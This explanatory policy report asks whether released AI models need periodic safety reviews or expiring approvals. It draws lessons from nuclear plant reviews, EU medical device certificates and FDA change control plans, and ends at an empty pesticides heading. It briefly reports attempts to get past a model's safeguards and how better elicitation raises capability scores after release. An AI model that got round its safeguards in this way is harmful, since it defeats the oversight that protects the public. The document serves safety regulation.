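# Periodic safety reviews and expiry dates for released AI models

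## Why an AI model may need a new safety review after release

Developers of advanced AI models usually assess a model's safety once, shortly before release, but people may use the model for years afterward. Some other industries repeat their safety assessments. Operators of nuclear power plants, for instance, commonly carry out a full review every ten years. Whether released AI models need similar reviews is an open question. A rule could require a new review at fixed intervals, or it could make approval to offer the model expire after a set period unless an authority renews it.

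A safety assessment can become inaccurate even if the AI model it describes has not changed. A model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour) do not corrode like the steel in a reactor, and they stay the same until somebody trains the model further.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers in ChatGPT and Codex, shows how much a model's test score can depend on the software used to run it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The model scored 13.3% on the public games with the benchmark's official software and 38.3% after a change to two settings, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model kept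 having to work out the game again. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with a summary. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, found a similar gap when it tested the later GPT-6 Astra. That model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

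Tests for dangerous skills work much like tests on puzzle games. Testers run the model inside some software, with some limit on effort, and count the successes. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluation, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the software and the effort limit is only a claim about a testing configuration.

### What changes when the weights do not

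Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do, and people get better at it after release. Often they let the model work for longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models between ten and a thousand times the usual budget of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath (a rough figure, since the test used only 12 problems) and by about as much on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. On HealthBench, a medical test, they rose by 0.3 points. So how outdated a small-budget score becomes can vary widely by field. The newer models also reached higher scores at large budgets, which suggests that a fixed-budget test on release day may understate a new model's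 abilities by more than it understated those of its predecessors.

New tools and new users change what a model can do in practice. After a model is released, other companies build software around it that its developer never tested. Poetiq, for example, built a system on Google's Gemini 3 Pro that scored 54% on an earlier ARC benchmark, when the best commercial model without such additions scored 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. AI models can also write this software. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), stronger models wrote helper programs for the small GPT-5.4-mini, and the best of these raised its average accuracy on four tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs from 0.49 to 0.91. Much of the gain came from handing work over to ordinary code, not from the small model becoming cleverer. This hardly matters for safety, since anyone who wants to misuse a model will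 use the whole system.

Falling prices can also make a model more dangerous after release. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that one recent model, given a small token budget, could finish hacking tasks that take a human expert about 40 minutes with 80% reliability. With a budget twenty times larger, it could finish tasks that take an expert about four hours with the same reliability. Few attackers may be able to afford the larger budget when a model is released, but many may be able to a year or two later.

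Attacks on safeguards improve too. A model may be able to help with a harmful request and decline only because of its training or a filter, and attackers keep looking for ways past both. Gizmodo reported that soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government came to believe it knew a way past the safeguards, and the episode ended with the models being disabled. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass.

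Finally, tests improve, and a better test can give a model a lower or higher score than before. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, once a standard programming test, because scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training. The research group Epoch AI kept using the test but overhauled its software and token limits in February 2026, then reran key models, according to the change log of its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

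### GPT-5, measured twice

The research organisation METR has published before-and-after figures for several models. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR published its figure for GPT-5 in August 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates for 14 older models. It used new software to run the tests and increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, with more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer.

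| Model | Earlier estimate, minutes (confidence interval) | January 2026 estimate, minutes (confidence interval) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |

This table supports only cautious conclusions, because the intervals overlap heavily and METR attributes most of the movement to the new tasks and random noise. For o3, METR also ran the old tasks on the new software and got 78 minutes, lower than before, so the whole increase seems to come from the new tasks. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the estimates for recent models, which lowered them by varying amounts of up to 20%. METR (2026) added that the choice of tasks alone often leaves an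 uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction.

Still, a regulator has to decide on the figures available. Suppose a rule barred any model with a time horizon above three hours. GPT-5 would have passed on the August 2025 estimate and failed on the January 2026 one. The August interval ran from about one hour to nearly five, so a regulator who looked at it as well as the central figure would have known from the start that GPT-5 could be over the limit, and might have asked for an early second review.

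METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models for which it had earlier figures. Some of the others were too far behind the leading models to matter for the trend, and some needed different test software. Others were no longer publicly available, which prevents outside reviewers from running and re-testing them.

### An age check that stopped answering

The testing of GPT-5 changed while the model stayed the same. A product can also stop using the model that its developer tested. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (November 2026), Stewart, Kraus and colleagues gave AI models recordings of children under 13 and asked whether the speaker was over 13, whether they were over 18, and how old they were. AI products increasingly use age predictions to decide which safeguards to apply.

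In May 2026, while the researchers were still collecting data, OpenAI retired one of the models, GPT-4o Audio Preview, and replaced it with gpt-audio. The new model refused to answer both yes-or-no questions on all 924 attempts at each. When asked for an age, it sometimes replied that it was ready to help and asked for the clip the researchers had already sent. It gave no error code or warning. A product using the new model would have put every user on child settings if it treated a missing answer as "child", or let every child through if it treated a missing answer as "adult".

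This before-and-after comparison has weaknesses. On the only set of clips that both models received, the old model had also refused the over-13 question in 94% of attempts. It had almost always answered on a second set, of classroom recordings, but the researchers never ran the successor on those. They also can't rule out that the audio failed to reach the new model. The corresponding author holds shares in Google's parent company, and the study included a Google model. These problems do little to weaken the researchers' advice to "treat certification as perishable". A validation describes one endpoint (the service address through which a provider offers a model) on one date, and the provider can replace the model behind it without notice. Stewart and colleagues therefore want any claim of compliance to name the endpoint and the test date, and want the company making the claim to repeat the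 test on a schedule.

The software around a model can also affect its output. In the same study, a fault in one version of a Google software library garbled the recordings before they reached the model, which then estimated a seven-year-old's age as 48. With a later version of the library, its estimate for the same recording was seven.

### Who must act, and what happens if nobody does

A rule could require a new test whenever the model changes instead of on a schedule, but then whoever must run the test has to know about the change. In the age-check case, the provider knew, but the company relying on the model might not have. The available rules differ mainly in whom they make responsible for noticing changes.

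A periodic review is a full reassessment of safety at a fixed interval, whether or not anyone knows of a problem. A triggered review follows an event, such as an incident, a change to the model or a new finding. Post-market monitoring means collecting information about a product's safety after it goes on sale or into use. An expiry date is the date an approval ends unless the authority has renewed it. A renewal is a new decision based on current evidence.

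| Arrangement | Who must act | If nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Periodic review | The developer or operator, when the date arrives | The product stays in use, and the responsible company is in breach of its duty |
| Triggered review | Whoever learns of the event | The product stays in use, perhaps with nobody aware of the problem |
| Post-market monitoring | The developer or operator, continuously | The product stays in use without new safety data |
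| Expiry date | The holder of the approval, who must apply, and the authority, which must decide | Permission lapses |

Under the first three arrangements, the product stays in use by default. If a review is late or finds something worrying, a regulator has to act against a product people already depend on. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, for example, developers are expected to update the safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but a late update does not by itself take a model off the market. With an expiry date, permission lapses unless the developer shows again that the model is safe enough. This protects the public if reviews are neglected, but a harmless product can also lose its permission because the reviewing office has a backlog.

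Monitoring cannot replace reassessment because it detects only what happens in use. If nobody has yet tried to elicit a dangerous skill, the logs will not show it. Ordinary monitoring would also have missed the failures in the age-estimation study, since every response was in the expected format.

### What a review has to settle

In several safety-critical industries, reviewers examine a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four parts: the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence, and the scope within which the argument holds. In the paper's sketch for an AI model, the scope accounts for later changes. It allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software, and for a certain amount of further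 training. Once either allowance is used up, the developer must prepare a new safety case. The numbers are only illustrative, but the sketch combines a time limit with a trigger and requires the developer to state in advance how much change the argument covers.

Any scheme for periodic reviews has to set their frequency, and the supply of reviewers limits how often they can happen. One round of METR's testing takes at least one to two weeks, and in May 2026 METR still had no time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

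Who does the review also matters. The developer knows the model best and can try things that outsiders cannot. But it benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous skills, so it has less reason to look for settings that would greatly raise the score than it does on a puzzle benchmark, where it wants a high one.

A new review can repeat the original test, which shows whether the product has changed, or use a newer one, which gives a better idea of what it can do now. A reviewer who changes both the tasks and the surrounding software cannot tell which of them changed the score without a cross-check like METR's. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which tested five models in three sets of surrounding software, warns that forecasts based on mixed set-ups have the same problem. Research offers limited help so far. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers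 on validating AI agents by their main concern and found 105 on behaviour and only 14 on whether a validation stays good over time.

If a developer runs a model on its own computers, a regulator can withdraw the model by ordering the developer to stop running it, and every user loses access at once. Nobody can remotely replace or withdraw downloaded copies of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. Because the copies can't be replaced remotely, their users avoid the problem that affected the age check. An expiry date would bind the developer and any company that has to answer to the regulator, but the downloaded files would keep working.

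## Ten-yearly safety reviews of nuclear power plants

The usual method for the ten-yearly review of a nuclear power plant comes from *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG-25, 2013), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA is an intergovernmental body that writes safety standards for nuclear facilities, and national regulators can adopt or adapt its guides. In 2025, the agency sent governments a draft revision for comment, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants* (DS535).

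Plants also have routine inspections, and special reviews after serious events. The IAEA recommends a periodic review as well because these checks can miss gradual or combined changes. Over the years, engineers may approve a dozen modifications, each safe on its own, that together draw too much power from one electrical supply. Safety standards also improve while a plant is running, and a routine inspection may never check an old plant against the new standards.

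### How a review proceeds

The operator carries out the review itself. It first agrees with the regulator on the scope, the timetable and the standards to use, and records them in a "basis document". The document also sets a cut-off date, after which the reviewers disregard new standards and new information. Without this date, teams working on different parts of the plant could judge it by different rules. But the process can take up to three years under the guide, so the results may be somewhat out of date by the time it ends.

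Several teams then work in parallel, each on some of the 14 "safety factors" into which the IAEA divides the review. They compare the plant with its licence and design documents, and with current standards. A reactor that opened in 1980 may comply fully with its licence and still fall well short of what a regulator would demand of a new one. The teams record a strength where the plant matches current good practice and a deviation where it falls short.

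Under the IAEA draft, the operator must remedy only the deviations that matter enough for safety. If it considers a deviation too minor to need action, it records its reasons and closes the matter. If a deviation has no "reasonably practicable" remedy, the operator records why and checks again after some years whether one has become available.

In the next step, called the global assessment, the operator considers the plant as a whole. A strength in one area can make up for a deviation in another, and several small deviations can add up to a serious problem. The operator has to justify running the plant with any remaining deviations. It then draws up a single prioritized plan of improvements with dates, most of which should fall well before the next review.

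The regulator examines the reports, may repeat some of the calculations with different software, and can ask for further improvements. Once it has agreed the plan with the operator, it decides whether the analyses and commitments behind the plant's licence are still valid, and changes the licence if necessary. If a reviewer finds an immediate danger, the operator must deal with it at once, without waiting for these steps.

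Since the operator is reviewing itself, the IAEA recommends using outside specialists wherever they would be more impartial than the operator's staff, for example to review the operator's organisation, safety culture and working conditions.

### The 14 safety factors

| Area | Safety factors, as named in DS535 | What reviewers examine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plant | 1. Plant design; 2. Actual condition of structures, systems and components; 3. Equipment qualification; 4. Ageing | Whether the design meets current standards, what state the equipment is in, and whether it would still work in an accident |
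| Safety analysis | 5. Deterministic safety analysis; 6. Probabilistic safety assessment; 7. Hazard analysis | What would happen in specified accidents, how likely accidents are, and what fires, floods, earthquakes and other hazards could do |
| Performance and experience | 8. Safety performance; 9. Feedback of operating experience | The plant's own record, and lessons from operation |
| Management | 10. Organisation, management system and safety culture; 11. Operational limits and procedures; 12. Human factors; 13. Emergency planning | Whether the people running the plant can do so safely and respond to an accident |
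| Environment | 14. Radiological impact on the environment | The effects of the plant's radioactive releases |

The list has changed little in two decades. *Periodic Safety Review*, a 2010 paper by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reproduces the 14 factors from the IAEA's 2003 guide, and most have the same names today. The ninth was then "use of experience from other plants and research findings", which makes it clearer than the current name does that reviewers should look beyond the plant itself.

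In its draft DS535, the IAEA keeps the ten-year interval but changes some of the procedure. It separates corrective actions, which bring a plant back into line with its licence, from improvements that go further, and it wants operators to begin urgent corrective actions before the review ends. Operators may reuse earlier assessments if nothing has changed since. In 2013 the IAEA wrote that the method might not suit plants being dismantled, but the draft has a chapter on them. The draft also covers plants made up of several identical small reactors, which an operator can review together.

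### Why ten years

In SSG-25, the IAEA called a ten-year interval reasonable "on the basis of international experience"; it did not calculate the figure. It listed eight kinds of change that are likely within that time, only one of which is physical ageing. The others include changes in standards and scientific knowledge, the combined effect of modifications, new operating experience, and changes in the plant's operation, surroundings, staff and management.

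The IAEA draft adds the lessons of a major event at another nuclear or industrial site and new information about hazards that change over time. Reviewers should also consider the effect of climate change on the plant's design. The draft warns against tying the interval to the refuelling schedule, because a plant that rarely needs new fuel still ages and its surroundings still change.

According to the IAEA, if reviews were more than ten years apart, operators would discover important problems later and would lose the knowledge of staff who had worked on the previous review.

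In the European Union, a 2014 amendment to the Euratom nuclear safety directive requires licence holders to reassess their plants at least every ten years. France had already introduced the same interval in a 2006 law. In Britain, condition 15 of the standard nuclear site licence requires periodic and systematic reviews of the safety case but does not set an interval, and the regulator expects a full review about every ten years.

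### The French 900-megawatt reactors

The French government authorises nuclear reactors with no expiry date, and a review every ten years sets the conditions for the next ten. The electricity company EDF runs 32 reactors of 900 megawatts, the oldest in the country. ASN, the French nuclear regulator at the time, described their fourth review in *Nuclear Power Plants Going Beyond 40 Years* (2021).

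These reactors share a design, so EDF first studied them together. It proposed the aims of this common phase in 2013, and ASN gave its position on them in 2016. After more studies and several rounds of consultation with experts and the public, ASN issued its requirements in February 2021. EDF also reviews each reactor separately to assess its condition and the hazards of its site. Most of the checks and upgrades take place during a shutdown of about six months.

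The first of these separate reviews, at Tricastin 1, took place in 2020, before ASN had issued the common requirements. The last, at Chinon B4, is due in 2031. After its report on a reactor, EDF has up to five years to finish the remaining work, or six for the first seven reactors. So although each reactor has a review every ten years, this round could take more than 20 years from the first study to the last upgrade.

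Some of the weaknesses EDF found were simple. Very heavy rain could enter by certain routes, high winds could hurl objects at equipment, and hydrogen could leak and explode in the battery-charging rooms. EDF planned to close off the routes, put up grids, and install equipment to detect and neutralise the hydrogen. Larger upgrades included an additional cooling system for the spent fuel pools and measures to stop a molten core from burning through the concrete beneath it. ASN aimed to bring the reactors close to the safety level of the newest designs.

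Operators cannot replace the reactor vessel or the containment building. EDF had to show that the steel in vessels without defects would last another ten years. Vessels with known manufacturing defects needed their own studies. ASN accepted EDF's programme on ageing but required extra tests of some emergency systems and faster changes to the equipment that recirculates cooling water after an accident.

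The cost of the review is hard to isolate. EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2021* puts the company's refurbishment programme for 2014–2025 at €49.4 billion, but that total covers far more than the review. EDF had raised the estimate in 2020, mostly because the review led to extra work.

EDF also had to put four or five of the reactors through the long shutdown every year, which ASN said significantly increased the industry's workload. ASN postponed some deadlines for industrial reasons where it considered this safe, according to World Nuclear News' *French regulator approves 50-year operation of 900 MWe reactors*. It also required EDF to publish a yearly report on its progress and on whether it and its contractors could finish in time. A regulator that gives many products the same review date should expect similar queues.

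ASN's successor, ASNR, considers that the fourth reviews are significantly improving safety. It is judging a programme it oversees, but inspectors can check the new cooling systems and flood defences because they are physical changes. According to the record published by the Assemblée nationale, a speaker at a parliamentary hearing on the regulator's annual report noted the regulator's concern that periodic reviews take too little account of climate change.

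### Why the United States does not use ten-yearly reviews

Federal law limits an American reactor's first licence to 40 years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can renew it for up to 20 years at a time, as often as the operator can justify. Congress chose 40 years for economic and antitrust reasons, but engineers then used that period in many of their safety calculations. By 2025, 97 reactors had received a first renewal and 13 of the 94 in operation had received a second, according to the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026.

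A renewal covers much less than a periodic review. The operator has to assess the environmental effects of running for longer and show that it can manage the ageing of long-lived parts that do not move, such as the reactor vessel and the piping. The renewal excludes pumps and other moving parts because routine maintenance is more likely to reveal their faults. The NRC also leaves out questions about the plant's current safety because it thinks it should deal with those immediately. An operator can apply up to 20 years before its licence expires, so some of the evidence may be old by the time the extra years begin.

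The United States once had something closer to a periodic review. In 1977 the NRC started a programme to compare older plants with newer standards because it was concerned that the differences might affect safety. It later moved many of the open questions into a programme for problems common to several plants. When it wrote its rules on licence renewal in the early 1990s, it considered but rejected a comprehensive review that would have brought each plant closer to current standards.

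The NRC said in its 2010 paper that it already watched plants closely enough. Two or three inspectors work full time at each plant, and together with visiting specialists they spend 6,000 to 10,000 hours a year inspecting it. They can respond to problems much sooner than a ten-yearly review would allow. After a reactor's automatic shutdown on 28 March 2010 revealed a problem with circuit-breaker indicators, the NRC alerted other operators on 14 April.

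American law also sets a different goal, requiring "adequate protection" of the public without mentioning continuous improvement. If the NRC wants an upgrade that is not necessary for adequate protection or for compliance with existing rules, it generally has to show that the upgrade would make the public substantially safer and that the benefit justifies the cost. In France, the burden is on the operator, which has to bring an old reactor closer to the level of new ones or explain why an improvement is impractical.

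There is some evidence that the American system works as well. The IAEA accepts continuous programmes as an alternative if they are thorough enough, and points out that they avoid many improvements falling due at once, as happened in France. An international review team that visited the United States in 2010 concluded that the American system sufficiently met the aims of periodic reviews. In 2015, NRC staff read a sample of summary reports from other countries' reviews and concluded that American oversight would have caught the same problems. This was a weak test, because the staff were judging their own system and already knew what the problems were.

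The NRC's own comparison in 2010 also found that the United States had not historically reviewed international standards when it assessed plant design, and that operators did not have to keep their probabilistic safety assessments up to date. The paper recommended that the NRC look more systematically at the findings of reviews abroad.

### What the reviews missed at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power for cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japanese operators had been doing ten-yearly reviews since the 1990s, covering operating experience and new technical knowledge. But the IAEA found in its 2015 report on the accident that Japanese rules had not required a systematic reassessment of external hazards such as tsunamis, and that nobody had done one for this plant. The month before the accident, after an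 assessment of the oldest reactor's ageing, the regulator had approved its operation beyond 40 years.

The plant's operator, TEPCO, had recalculated the tsunami hazard outside these reviews. The original design allowed for a wave of about 3 metres, based on a tsunami from Chile in 1960. In 2002, TEPCO calculated a height of 5.7 metres using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and made modest changes such as raising some pump motors. In 2008, a trial calculation based on a government earthquake scenario gave a height of up to 15.7 metres, while the ground around the four oldest reactors was 10 metres above sea level.

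TEPCO doubted the scenario and asked the engineers' society to study it, but added no further protection in the meantime. The 2011 tsunami reached roughly the height in the trial calculation. A commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made. It found that both TEPCO and the regulator had known for years that a tsunami above ground level could cut off all power, and that the regulator had grown too close to the industry to insist on changes.

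A shorter interval would probably not have prevented the accident, because TEPCO had the crucial figure almost three years beforehand. Including hazard analysis in the ten-yearly review would have helped by making somebody responsible for the question. Even then, a reviewer who compared the plant with the accepted standard would probably have used the engineers' 2002 method, and the plant would have passed. To catch the danger, the review would have had to consider credible research that was not yet a standard, and the regulator would have had to demand precautions while the experts still disagreed.

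After the accident, regulators elsewhere acted before the next scheduled review. The NRC required American operators to re-evaluate their earthquake and flooding hazards with up-to-date methods, which suggests that continuous oversight had not kept all the estimates current. In 2012, ASN ordered French plants to install a "hardened safety core", a set of equipment that can survive extreme natural hazards. EDF is completing it on the 900-megawatt reactors during their fourth periodic reviews. The review triggered by the accident identified what the French plants needed, and the ten-yearly shutdowns gave EDF time to install much of it.

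### Which safety factors apply to an unchanging AI model

Most of the 14 safety factors are unrelated to wear. The table lists what each could mean for a model whose weights stay the same.

| Nuclear safety factor | Possible counterpart for an AI model |
| --- | --- |
| Equipment qualification; ageing | None for the weights |
| Actual condition | Whether the product still uses the model, software and settings that the developer tested |
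| Plant design | How the safeguards compare with current good practice |
| Deterministic and probabilistic analysis | What the model could do in specified cases of misuse or accident, and how likely these are, given current elicitation |
| Hazard analysis | New attacks on safeguards, new tools and new kinds of user |
| Safety performance | Incidents and near misses involving the model |
| Feedback of operating experience | Incidents with other models, and new research |
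| Organisation; procedures; human factors | Whether enough staff monitor the model, what limits apply to its use, and how far people rely on it |
| Emergency planning | Whether the developer can quickly restrict or withdraw the model |
| Radiological impact | Effects on people who do not use the model |

The factor on actual condition also has a counterpart in AI systems, though it sounds purely physical. The IAEA warns that the first review of an older plant may reveal differences between the plant and its design documents. An age check has much the same problem if the provider replaces the model behind it.

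American licence renewal would be a poor template for AI. It covers only ageing, which would leave almost nothing to examine in an AI model. The American system can be that narrow only because inspectors are at the plant every day. A country that wanted to renew approvals of AI models in this way would first need comparable oversight between renewals.

France had only 56 reactors in operation at the start of 2026, not counting the new one at Flamanville, according to ASNR, so a regulator can get to know each of them. AI models appear in far more products than that. Many of these products use the same model, so the French practice of studying a shared design once and each site separately could help. A reviewer could assess the model's general abilities once, then check the tools, safeguards and users of each important product.

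Reactors run for decades, so an operator can spend three years on a review and still have most of the ten-year period left. Many AI models are in service for only a short time, and a model might be retired before a review that long is finished.

Reactor safety science also changes slowly enough that reviewers can set a cut-off date and work from it for years. ASN settled the aims of the French review in 2016, and EDF is still working towards them. Tests of AI models change much faster, as METR's revision of its GPT-5 estimate showed. A review of an AI model that ignored new methods for even a year could miss much of what had changed since the model's release.

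## European approvals that expire: medical devices and pesticides

The European Union puts expiry dates on its approvals of medical devices and of the active substances in pesticides. In both systems, so many reviews ran late that the authorities postponed the expiry dates, often more than once. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing most of these dates.

### How device certificates work

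Under EU law, medical devices range from sticking plasters to pacemakers. They can also be software, such as a program that looks for tumours in X-rays. The law sorts devices into four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. To sell a device above class I, a manufacturer generally first needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products. Most notified bodies are private companies that charge the manufacturer a fee.

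Article 56 of the EU Medical Devices Regulation limits a certificate to five years (Advisera, *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*). The notified body can extend it by up to five years at a time, after a re-assessment.

Annex VII of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) sets out what the re-assessment covers. The manufacturer must summarise every change to the device and what it has learned from post-market monitoring. It must also report outside developments, such as new standards, new treatments for the same condition, new findings about materials and results from comparable devices. The notified body pays particular attention to clinical data collected since the last certification.

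Manufacturers have to go through renewal even if the product has hardly changed. COCIR, a trade association for makers of medical imaging equipment and health software, says in *Re-certification under MDR IVDR FAQs* (2025) that renewal focuses on changes and on experience with the device, and does not repeat the whole original assessment. It adds that the notified body will already have reviewed any substantial change when the manufacturer made it. That is a fair argument against checking the same changes twice. But a new treatment or a new finding about a material is not a change to the device, so it would not have triggered an earlier review.

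Between renewals, manufacturers of devices in the three higher classes write periodic safety update reports. Article 86 of the regulation requires an update at least once a year for classes IIb and III and at least every two years for class IIa. Each report summarises the monitoring data, describes any corrective action and states whether the device's benefits still outweigh its risks. It also gives the sales volume and an estimate of the number and characteristics of the device's users, which helps readers judge whether ten complaints came from a hundred users or a hundred thousand. For implants and class III devices, the notified body must evaluate the report.

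### The backlog and the 2023 extension

The regulation replaced older rules on 26 May 2021. It requires stronger clinical evidence, even for devices that were already on sale, so manufacturers needed new certificates to keep selling them. Certificates issued under the old rules could remain valid until 26 May 2024 at the latest.

The Commission published figures on the backlog when it proposed an extension in January 2023. In April 2022 there were 22,793 valid certificates under the old rules. Of these, 1,387 were due to expire in 2022, 4,311 in 2023, and 17,095 in the first five months of 2024. By October 2022, manufacturers had made 8,120 applications under the new rules and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The notified bodies estimated they would have issued about 7,000 by May 2024 at their current pace.

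Besides the bad timing, notified bodies were issuing certificates too slowly to replace them all every five years. Their total rose from 1,990 to 7,000 in 19 months, or about 3,200 a year. Replacing the 22,793 old certificates evenly over five years would have required about 4,600 a year. At the actual pace, notified bodies could have kept up only if each certificate lasted about seven years. This comparison is rough, because a first assessment under stricter rules takes more work than a renewal, and manufacturers may have dropped some old products.

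In March 2023 an EU law postponed the deadline to 31 December 2027 for higher-risk devices and 31 December 2028 for the rest, according to the Council of the EU's *Council takes action to mitigate risk of medical devices shortage*. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to keep hospitals from losing devices only because nobody had assessed them in time. EUbusiness reported that the extension had conditions meant to limit it to safe devices. Manufacturers also had to apply for a new certificate by 26 May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by September 2024.

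The backlog came from the change of rules, not from ordinary five-yearly renewals. But certificates issued close together will also expire close together five years later. The law firm Osborne Clarke thinks the five-year limit has itself contributed to bottlenecks, because many devices need a full reassessment at about the same time. If COCIR is right that renewals take less work than first assessments, the next wave should be easier to handle than the last.

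### The proposal to end the five-year limit

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) includes a new Article 56, under which the validity of certificates "shall not be limited in time, unless in exceptional cases". Notified bodies would instead carry out periodic reviews while a certificate is in force. The reviews would have to take account of progress in the field and be proportionate to the device's risk class.

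| | Current rule | Commission's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validity of a certificate | Five years at most | Unlimited, except where the notified body justifies a limit |
| Full reassessment of the device | At renewal | Periodic reviews, with no set interval |
| Safety update reports | Every year or every two years, depending on class | Less often, depending on class |
| Routine audits of the manufacturer | Every year | Every two years where there are no safety issues |
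| Unannounced audits | At least once every five years | Only for a specific reason |
| Checks on notified bodies | Full reassessment every five years | Monitoring by joint teams at least every two years |

The Commission wants to end renewals mostly because of cost. It argues that they create administrative burden, uncertainty and unnecessary expense, and estimates that the whole proposal would save more than €3 billion a year. *Medical devices simplifying the rules* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026) reports that an earlier evaluation found the current rules led to unnecessary costs and bottlenecks and delayed patients' access to devices. The Commission's explanation for ending renewals gave no figure for how often they uncover a problem, which would be the best guide to what the EU would lose without them.

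German and other manufacturers' trade associations had made this change one of their main demands in a 2023 white paper, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). When the Commission invited comments in autumn 2025 on revising the rules, companies and business associations sent 260 of the 427 valid submissions, and consumer organisations sent one. The Commission found broad support for simplification, but most of it may have come from the businesses that pay for the current system.

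Baker McKenzie points out that no one has yet decided how often a "periodic" review should take place. If no one does, each notified body could set its own interval, and a manufacturer could choose the body with the longest one. In August 2026, *Euro Roundup*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the notified bodies' trade group had asked for access to Eudamed, the EU's device database, so that the bodies could target their reviews at the riskiest products.

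Besides reducing audits and reports, the Commission wants to move some devices, including some software, into lower risk classes. Because periodic reviews depend on the class, a diagnostic program could get a lighter review for that reason too. Several member states welcomed the general aim but were cautious about the cumulative effect of the simplifications, according to the Council of the EU's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* reports that the industry group MedTech Europe thought the reforms did not go far enough.

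The Commission would keep time limits in some cases, such as when a breakthrough device goes on sale with limited clinical data on condition that the manufacturer collects more. The notified body could issue a certificate for a fixed period and extend it once the data arrived. An AI regulator following the same principle would probably put a time limit on most new frontier models, because on release day there is little evidence of how people will use them.

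The proposal is not yet law. By June 2026, a working group of member states had almost finished its first read-through, and the Council expected more work before it could agree on a position. The European Parliament's health committee had a draft report by July, which the trade association Pharma Deutschland welcomed in *Medizinprodukte-Verordnung* (2026). The whole Parliament aims to vote early in 2027, and it must then agree on a text with the Council. The proposal would also exempt AI-enabled devices from most of the AI Act, under which certificates also expire.

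### American clearances and change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not put expiry dates on its ordinary device clearances. It clears most moderate-risk devices after the manufacturer shows they are substantially equivalent to devices already on sale. The riskiest devices need a fuller approval, which does not expire either. Companies must register with the FDA every year, but registration involves no new safety assessment.

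The FDA relies instead on post-market monitoring and triggered reviews. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the agency can order a recall. Manufacturers also need a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness.

This last rule is awkward for AI devices, whose makers may want to retrain them several times a year. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance on AI devices, a plan has three parts:

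- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data to use and the results the new version must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to release a version retrained on images from new scanners, provided that this version misses no more strokes than the old one on a fixed set of test scans. If the company wants the software to detect tumours as well, it has to go back to the FDA. The Commission's proposal would allow similar plans in the EU.

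A change control plan covers only the manufacturer's changes. The stroke software might also become less accurate because a hospital buys different scanners or starts treating older patients, and nobody would have to apply to the FDA. Monitoring might not reveal this, since doctors can't report a stroke that both they and the software missed. The Paragon Health Institute, an American health policy think tank, has proposed periodic revalidation for some AI devices. Regularly retesting a device on recent scans with known diagnoses could detect such a decline even if nobody had reported a problem.

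A regulator could combine the two methods for general AI models, much as Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch combines a limit on further training with a time limit.

### Time limits on pesticides

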